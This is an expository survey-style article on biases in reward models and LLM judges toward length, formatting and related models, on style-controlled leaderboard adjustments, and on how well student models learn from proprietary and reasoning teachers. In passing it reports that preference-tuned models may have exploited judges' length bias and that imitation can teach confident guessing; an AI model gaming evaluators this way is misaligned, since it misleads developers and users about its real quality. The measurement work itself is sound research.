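Switching to a different reward model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's biases. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also give slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built from, or from its close relatives, regardless of their training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between reward and the style of particular language models. The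 correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual models, which is enough to reorder candidates with similar scores.

A researcher who ranks models by reward should therefore keep the evaluating reward model out of training and check the result with another kind of evaluator. When *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used a Skywork reward model as the standard for the finished models, it removed that model from the set that supplied training rewards, and it also used GPT models to judge win rates on the same 500 prompts. Developers of open models do not always disclose which reward model they used, so outsiders cannot always confirm that the evaluator is independent.

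## How much do length and formatting decide the result?

A second evaluator will not expose a preference that it shares with the first. The best-documented shared preference is for long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold text, and it can change a model's rank substantially. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives an example from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on the site by raw votes, but 1st with the site's default adjustment for length and formatting. The same adjustment moved Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

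### What people favour

Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning, after controlling for which model wrote it. Their fullest analysis covered 127,092 French votes. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. Between two evenly matched models, these correspond to win rates of about 52.6% and 52%. The effects are small in any single vote, but a model that consistently writes longer answers or uses more bold text benefits in every vote.

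Extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among those longer than it.

These correlations don't show whether voters favoured longer answers for their length or because those answers tended to be better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment in *JudgmentBench*. Practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards of quality. The better piece was almost always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker pieces to roughly reverse the difference in length, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the pairs again. The better piece's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

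Suppose length adds $L$ to the longer piece's win rate and everything else adds $Q$ to the better one's. Then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. On this reckoning, about two-thirds of the better piece's original advantage went with its length. The estimate is rough, and the rewritten pieces may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words.

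Not all readers prefer longer answers. Hou and colleagues studied the choices of 102 researchers, who were 1.2 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when its length relative to the alternative increased by one standard deviation. This difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What judges favour

Across the four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner. Across all these pairs, the winner was on average 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better among answers to the same question.

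Some of those longer answers may have deserved to win, so comparing judges with people on the same pairs is more informative. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

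On the scientific answers, Hou and colleagues found that general-purpose judges, including Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork-Critic-70B's preference for them was negligible. They suggest this may be because Skywork-Critic was the only judge trained as a reward model. Telling the judges to disregard length hardly helped, since each gave the same verdict with and without the instruction at least 97% of the time.

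Soumik tested padding and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
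|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, choosing it over the cut one at least 88% of the time, but three of them also favoured padded answers.

The last column comes from pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, simple code for headings, lists and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people generally prefer, but the gap is wide. The gap matters for student models because they pick up their teacher's layout, which may also lead a judge to favour its own students.

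### JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures 12 biases in the same way. Seven concern an answer's surface: length, attractive formatting, citations, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail. The others concern position, claims that most people prefer one answer, a phrase suggesting the second answer is a correction, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

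For each bias, the researchers started with 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. To test a surface feature, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add it to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better, and the researchers dropped the pairs that failed.

The benchmark's *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was right on 258 of the 291 length pairs before the rewriting. It got 29 of those wrong afterward, a rate of 11.2%.

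| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| RewardBench 2's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

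The last two are reward models, and only nine of the tests were run on them. Both were about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one was twice as susceptible to bias. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to bias. The Skywork model's result on length was 15.5%, so the finding about Skywork-Critic does not extend to every Skywork model.

The rate exaggerates bias in the best judges because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. Auto-J changed 1,149 for the worse and 201 for the better, and its accuracy fell by 21 points. The rate may also understate bias, because the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro removed pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini itself, so some of the most misleading pairs are probably missing.

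### Taking length out of a win rate

A model could easily raise its raw AlpacaEval win rate by writing longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

Their remedy is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For candidate $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the candidate wins is

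$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities. The expression inside it has three terms:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the candidate's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term uses the difference between the answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of such differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length sways the judge when this candidate is competing.
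- The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

Once they have the coefficients, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the new predictions over all 805 instructions.

Take a candidate with a general advantage of −0.4 and a $\phi_m$ of 1, and suppose there are only three instructions:

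| Instruction | Extra length, in units of $s$ | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win | With equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 70% | 52% |
| Summary of a report | 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 64% | 40% |
| Computer program | 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.5 | 39% | 29% |
| **Average** | | | | **58%** | **41%** |

For the letter, the terms add up to $-0.4 + 0.76 + 0.5 = 0.86$, and $\sigma(0.86)$ is 70%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.1 and the probability is 52%. The candidate appeared to beat the baseline, but the regression attributes its lead to length.

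On the real leaderboard, the length adjustment raised a June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. Its answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. The adjustment generally helped proprietary models, while the models that lost the most were open ones tuned on preferences. Dubois and colleagues think these models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

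The adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It had less effect on Claude 2.1, where the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank only from 15 points to 12. Either the detailed answers were better or the regression missed part of the effect of length. The method is also less reliable when a candidate's answers are almost always much longer than the baseline's, because the verdicts then provide little evidence about how the two would compare at equal length.

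### Style control in Arena and Arena-Hard

Arena's *style control* applies the same idea to its Bradley–Terry model. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, each comparison gets four extra terms, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. In natural-log units,

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\beta_a - \beta_b + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength and $z_f$ is the standardised value of $(f_a - f_b)/(f_a + f_b)$ for feature $f$. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each candidate, whereas Arena fits one $\gamma_f$ for all models.

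In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong but one writes answers one standard deviation longer, the model with longer answers has a $\sigma(0.249)$, or 56%, chance of winning. Without style control, that would look like a lead of 43 points on Arena's scale. Style control attributes the extra wins to length, so the two models tie. One standard deviation more of lists, headings or bold text added only 3 to 5 points. These features are correlated with length, and when LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists more than tripled.

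With all four terms included, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. The same paper estimated the length coefficient at 0.169 and 0.394 in two rounds of its own votes, so a coefficient from one study may not suit another study's voters.

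Arena-Hard adds the same kind of terms to its own fit, using the judge's verdicts instead of votes, and reports the win rate against the baseline with the style differences set to zero. In the scores that Liu and colleagues compiled for 23 models in 2025, this adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 1st and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 8th to 2nd. Haiku was also 8th of the 23 in Arena's style-controlled ranking, so for that model the adjustment made Arena-Hard agree less with human voters.

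### Does the adjustment remove quality too?

LMSYS illustrates the main weakness of style control with a mathematics answer that shows its working, which is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right. Because the regression captures only that longer answers win more often, it may attribute wins to length that were due to the working. A model that habitually shows its working would then lose points. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a related distinction between qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. Someone who asked for a full explanation would want both.

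Correcting reward models for length can improve or worsen them. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* subtracted an estimate of length's effect from the scores of 33 reward models and raised their RewardBench results by 3.11 points on average. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two other methods that made reward models less accurate overall. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where human annotators favoured the longer answer.

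Defenders of AlpacaEval's length adjustment usually point out that it raised the correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, had rewarded length more than voters did, though with 38 models the improvement fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It does not show that the adjusted score measures quality. Arena had no style control at the time, so its votes still reflected the voters' own preference for length, and a benchmark could match them perfectly if it rewarded length as much as the voters did.

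The improvement also did not appear in Liu and colleagues' later comparison, where both adjustments slightly lowered the correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking. The evidence is mixed, though, because length control did help AlpacaEval when they averaged its ranking with IFEval's.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with a measure that does not depend on preferences, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many ability tests. Across the 38 models that appeared in both, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation on each of six narrower tests. None of the seven reductions from the formatting adjustment was statistically clear, but there was no sign that it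 brought the ranking closer to ability.

Adjusting for length and formatting does not account for every way of pleasing a judge. Answers with no useful content have scored highly on automatic benchmarks. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model leads in both, the features adjusted for probably don't explain its lead. If it leads in only one, as GPT-5.3 did on Compar:IA, they argue that the votes can't show whether those features explain the lead, and that finding out would take an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

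## Did students of proprietary models learn ability or only style?

Because voters and judges reward how an answer looks, a student model can do well on a preference benchmark by copying its teacher's style without learning its abilities. Many people overlooked this possibility in spring 2023. Alpaca had just tied with its teacher when LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The view spread through the technology industry that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones.

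### The False Promise

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this view in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own students of ChatGPT from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, and the rest was 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

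About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When GPT-4 was the judge, its ratings showed the same trends, although it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Ratings rose with the size of the base model, but soon levelled off as the researchers added data.

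The factual tests gave a very different result. Natural Questions asks for short facts, such as who sang a particular song. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

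Training on broad conversations made both models worse. It also brought little or no improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or on HumanEval, a programming test. In contrast, training on the narrow dataset closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT.

Meanwhile, the students' style grew steadily closer to ChatGPT's. The last column shows how closely a second ChatGPT answer matched the first, which is roughly the best match any imitator could achieve.

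| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Base model | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

### Why the crowd and the tests disagreed

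One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT and the best student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was entirely wrong. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had to research it to tell which answer was more accurate.

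The ratings did reflect a real improvement, though, because the base models often failed to follow instructions and the students stayed on task. The researchers had also removed coding prompts that crowd workers could not reliably check, which left an easier set of requests. A student could do well on these and still have much less knowledge than ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. A student that never learned a fact can still learn to copy ChatGPT's confident way of answering, so imitation may train it to guess. They concluded that developers of open models should improve their base models rather than imitate proprietary ones. They acknowledged that far larger and more varied imitation datasets might succeed, and that ChatGPT's scores might be inflated if its training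 data had included the tests.

### Scores for separate skills

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade answers to 1,740 instructions, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for skills such as factuality and readability. Vicuna almost matched GPT-3.5 on readability and conciseness but was far behind on logic and background knowledge. Ten human labellers graded answers to a sample of 200 instructions and found much the same pattern. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the gap in logic and factuality largely closed. Ye and colleagues suspected that Claude was too weak in those skills to grade them.

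They also compared two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA students, one (Alpaca) taught by a version of InstructGPT and the other trained on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's student did better than Alpaca on all 12 skills, including logic and factuality, but scored below GPT-3.5 on every one, even though GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also the judge, which may have exaggerated its student's lead over Alpaca. The shortfall against GPT-3.5 is more convincing, because any favouritism towards the student would have made that shortfall look smaller.

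### How far the camels went

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tuned LLaMA 13B separately on 12 datasets and tested each model on both ability and preference. The table shows six of the paper's training sets. The last column is the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared each answer with text-davinci-003's.

| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Code | Other languages | AlpacaEval |
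|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.2 | |
| Flan V2, from older language datasets | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 3.2% |
| Human-written step-by-step reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 47.8 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca's instructions, GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 70.5% |
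| Tülu, a mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 56.5% |

Tuning on Flan improved knowledge the most but produced the lowest win rate. Flan's answers are very short, and across the 13B models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens per answer. Ye and colleagues found that a model tuned on Flan was about as good as the others when the correct answer was under five words.

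The preference scores also hid large differences in ability. The 13B ShareGPT model had a win rate of 70.5%, compared with 61.8% for a 65B Tülu model, but the Tülu model was better on all five ability tests and scored 59 in maths to the smaller model's 27. A 7B Tülu model also scored higher on AlpacaEval than a 65B model tuned only on human-written data, but 18 expert annotators marked more of the 65B model's answers as acceptable.

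These results partly contradict *The False Promise*, because ShareGPT data improved knowledge, maths and code. The testing conditions may explain some of the difference. Gudibande and colleagues gave five examples before the MMLU questions, while Wang and colleagues gave none, so their base model may have lost marks for not answering in the right form. But the maths score nearly doubled even though that test came with eight worked examples. Wang and colleagues agreed that no open model came close to the best proprietary ones (ChatGPT scored 76 in maths). But they argued that imitation could teach more than style, and could bring large gains if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

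### Students of reasoning models

The 2023 students learned mostly from finished answers. A reasoning model writes a long *reasoning trace* before it answers, where it works through the problem, checks steps and abandons attempts that fail. Once developers could see the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and a few other models, they could train students on the reasoning as well as the answers.

DeepSeek did this itself with 800,000 samples from R1, an open-weight model. The students in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) received only ordinary tuning on these samples, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage each model got right on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

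| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1's 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1's 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

An authoritative tone does not raise scores on these tests, because each answer is either right or wrong. However, beating GPT-4o does not show how much the students learned from R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records that the 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already specialised in mathematics. A fairer comparison is between two models with the same 32B base. The one DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0 on AIME, while the one trained to copy R1's traces scored 72.6.

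Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, give a comparison from before and after training. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |

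They removed training examples that closely resembled test questions, and did not run the first, second and fourth tests until they had finished designing the dataset. More data also kept helping, unlike in 2023. Their first 7B model, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 14.3 on AIME 2024, and successive versions scored 29.3, 60.7 and 69.0 as the dataset grew to 1.2 million. The questions and teacher also changed between versions, so the added data does not explain all of the improvement.

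AIME has only 30 questions, so single scores are unreliable. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), R1's 32B student scored from 60 to 80 on AIME 2024 in repeated runs, averaging about 71. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) remeasured the 7B student at 52.3 ± 6.3, close to DeepSeek's figure. Noise of this size cannot explain a rise from 8 to 53. Students of later teachers scored higher still. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), a student trained on traces from AM-Thinking-v1 reached 84.3 on AIME 2024, above R1 itself.

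### When copying style helps

Students of reasoning models also copied style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that R1's student roughly matched R1 in how often it used logical connectors and words that sound like a person thinking aloud. Copying a reasoning model's style can make the student more accurate, because a habit of checking the last step can catch an error, whereas a bulleted list in a chat answer can't correct a false statement.

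It may not let the student solve problems that were previously out of reach. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish *accuracy*, the chance of solving a question in one attempt, from *capability*, the chance of solving it at least once in many. If the chance of success in one attempt is $p$, then over $k$ attempts it is

$$p_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

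Suppose a base model solves one question 40% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, the student solves the first question 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 21% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each question, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the student can solve only the first.

Kim and colleagues saw this pattern in a student trained only on questions its base model could already sometimes solve. The student's accuracy rose but its capability did not, and it got worse at the hardest questions. DeepSeek's own student improved in both accuracy and capability. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge in R1's samples, but they did not measure that knowledge directly, and the much broader training data could have helped in other ways.

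Very small students can still copy the style of solutions without learning the reasoning. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained students on solutions unlike those they would have written themselves. Given a trigonometry problem about a sequence of 2,023 numbers, the 1.5B student repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over, while the 7B student finished the argument and got the right answer. With five passes through the data, the 7B and 8B students eventually learned more from these unfamiliar solutions than from familiar ones on most tests, but the 1.5B student never did.

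### Which part of the 2023 conclusion survives

Imitation can teach problem solving and coding, so the 2023 conclusion was too broad, but the later successes fit the exceptions that Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for. Imitation had worked with their narrow dataset, and the later reasoning datasets concentrate on mathematics, code and science. The later base models were also stronger, and the datasets were much larger. If R1's samples averaged just 2,000 tokens, they would total 1.6 billion tokens, more than ten times the largest amount tested in 2023.

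There is less evidence of gains outside those subjects. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with under a billion parameters whose teachers were the same size but differed in whether they reasoned. On article summaries, scored without regard to the teacher's persona, the reasoning teacher's student got 76.2 and the other student got 57.0. The two students did about equally well at sorting texts into fixed categories.

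The finding about factual knowledge has held up better. None of these results shows that a student can learn its teacher's factual knowledge from general conversation, and the only test in Guha and colleagues' table on which scores did not improve was a very hard exam of expert knowledge.

The warning about preference scores also still holds, and these scores can understate ability as well as overstate it. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and was not trained to please readers. It scored 77.9 on AIME 2024, about twice the 39.2 of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with the same base. Yet its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was only 24.7%, compared with 70.0% for V3. Some of that gap reflected real faults, since R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and followed precise instructions much less reliably.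 But someone choosing a model for mathematics by win rate alone would have picked the weaker one.

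## Which teacher produces the best student?

When a developer trains a student on another model's answers, the strongest model available is often not the best teacher. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), which proposes a method of choosing teachers, notes that researchers saw this first in older kinds of machine learning and later in language models. Some of the evidence comes from judges and some from tests with correct answers, and which teacher looks best can depend on the measure.

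### Twenty teachers and five students

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu and colleagues gave the same 100,000 instructions to 19 open models from six families. They tuned five base models, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, separately on each teacher's answers, which made 95 students. They also used GPT-4 as a twentieth teacher, but for only one of the base models.

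A student's score is the mean of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its ordinary win rate on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 models judge the responses on both benchmarks. The appendix adds a larger student and some repeated runs but no other judges, so all these scores measure what GPT-4 models prefer.

The test of GPT-4 as a teacher used a different set of 100,000 instructions, some from real chatbot conversations. The student was Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B.

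| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.01% | 19.20% | 13.1% | 16.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.70% | 16.09% | 13.7% | 14.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.31% | 13.93% | 12.4% | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.33% | 13.50% | 10.6% | 12.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.10% | 9.52% | 8.3% | 8.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.68% | 10.55% | 6.7% | 8.62 |
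| GPT-4 | 5.70% | 6.63% | 4.8% | 5.72 |

GPT-4 came last by a wide margin, even though a judge that favoured its own students would have raised this score. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were shorter than the open models' and that the judges rated them lower for that reason.

By their own results, this explains only a small part of the gap. Qwen2.5-72B's student led GPT-4's by 15.31 points on raw win rate and by 12.57 points after length control, which removed less than a fifth of the lead. The adjustment may have missed some of the effect of length, and it does not cover formatting. GPT-4's short answers may also have made its student worse, for instance by leaving out explanations it could have learned from, and a length adjustment would probably not correct for that.

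The teacher's family mattered more than its size. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest teachers, produced better students than Llama 3.1 405B for all five base models, although the difference was negligible for Qwen2.5-3B. Its students scored 9.3 on average, compared with 6.5 for Llama's. Perhaps GPT-4 models give higher scores to the way Gemma answers, and a small student can copy this more easily than it can copy a large model's abilities. That seems more plausible than the 2-billion-parameter model having more to teach in general, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't measure correctness.

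### Smaller teachers from the same family

Comparing teachers from the same model family removes some differences in style. Xu and colleagues name five such pairs in which the smaller model was usually the better teacher, and call this the "Larger Models' Paradox". For each pair, the table shows how many students did better with the smaller teacher and that teacher's average lead across all five students. The last column gives the number of leads above 0.91 points, a threshold explained below.

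| Smaller and larger teacher | Students better with the smaller | Average lead | Leads above 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Small and Medium | 5 of 5 | 1.46 | 4 |
| Qwen2 7B and 72B | 5 of 5 | 1.37 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 4 of 5 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | 4 of 5 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 4 of 5 | 0.16 | 0 |

Chance differences in the training data can produce gaps of this size. Xu and colleagues drew four random samples of 80,000 instructions from their 100,000 and tuned Minitron-4B on each. The four students scored between 12.52 and 13.43, a range of 0.91 points. The samples overlapped heavily, so scores from separate samples would probably have varied more. The Phi-3 and Qwen2 results are convincing and the Gemma result fairly so, but the Llama result could easily be noise.

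Within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger teachers were still usually better. Llama 3 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3 8B for every student, and Qwen2.5-72B was the best Qwen2.5 teacher for four of the five students. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which learned most from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its own instruction-tuned version.

The pattern was weaker when the student was Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B was still a better teacher than the 405B model (18.0 against 15.9), but Qwen2.5's 7B and 32B models were nearly equal, and Gemma 2 27B was slightly better than the 9B model. This may be because larger students can learn more from larger teachers, but results from a single student are weak evidence for that.

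A student's score can depend as much on which of the teacher's answers it trains on as on the teacher's size. Xu and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write five answers to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Training on the best answers instead of the worst raised one student's score by 1.9 points and another's by 2.3.

Other early results with GPT-4 as the judge are mixed. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) had teacher models continue 80,000 pieces of web text and tuned Llama 2 7B on the continuations. The tuned model scored 4.59 on MT-Bench with Llama 2 7B Chat as the teacher, 4.93 with GPT-3.5 and 5.12 with GPT-4 Turbo, so the stronger teachers did better. The order was the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of ability tests scored without a judge. But when they used the three sizes of Claude 3 as teachers, with fewer texts, the best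 teacher was Haiku, the smallest, for Mistral 7B; Sonnet, the middle one, for Llama 3 8B; and Opus, the largest, for Llama 3 70B.

### Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Xu and colleagues attribute their paradox to *compatibility*, or how well the teacher's answers suit the student. They compare a large teacher's answers to a good college textbook, which may be no use to a primary school child.

They measure compatibility by the loss $L$ that the base model has on the teacher's answers before any training. A high loss means the base model finds the answers unlikely. Low loss alone isn't enough, because a teacher that gave the same dull reply to everything would soon be easy to predict. They therefore start with the average reward $r$ that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, treat it like the return on an investment, and discount it for the risk that the student cannot learn from them.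 The result is *Compatibility-Adjusted Reward* (CAR):

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the discount. If it is zero, CAR is simply the reward. Xu and colleagues use 3.

Suppose one teacher's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.8, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.6. If these losses are per token, the student gives a probability of about 45% to a typical token from the first teacher and 55% to one from the second.

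| Teacher | Reward | Loss | Discount factor | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.8 | $1 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.4$ | 2.94 |
| Second | 9 | 0.6 | $1 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.8$ | 3.21 |

CAR favours the second teacher despite its lower reward, and would do so for any reward above 8.24.

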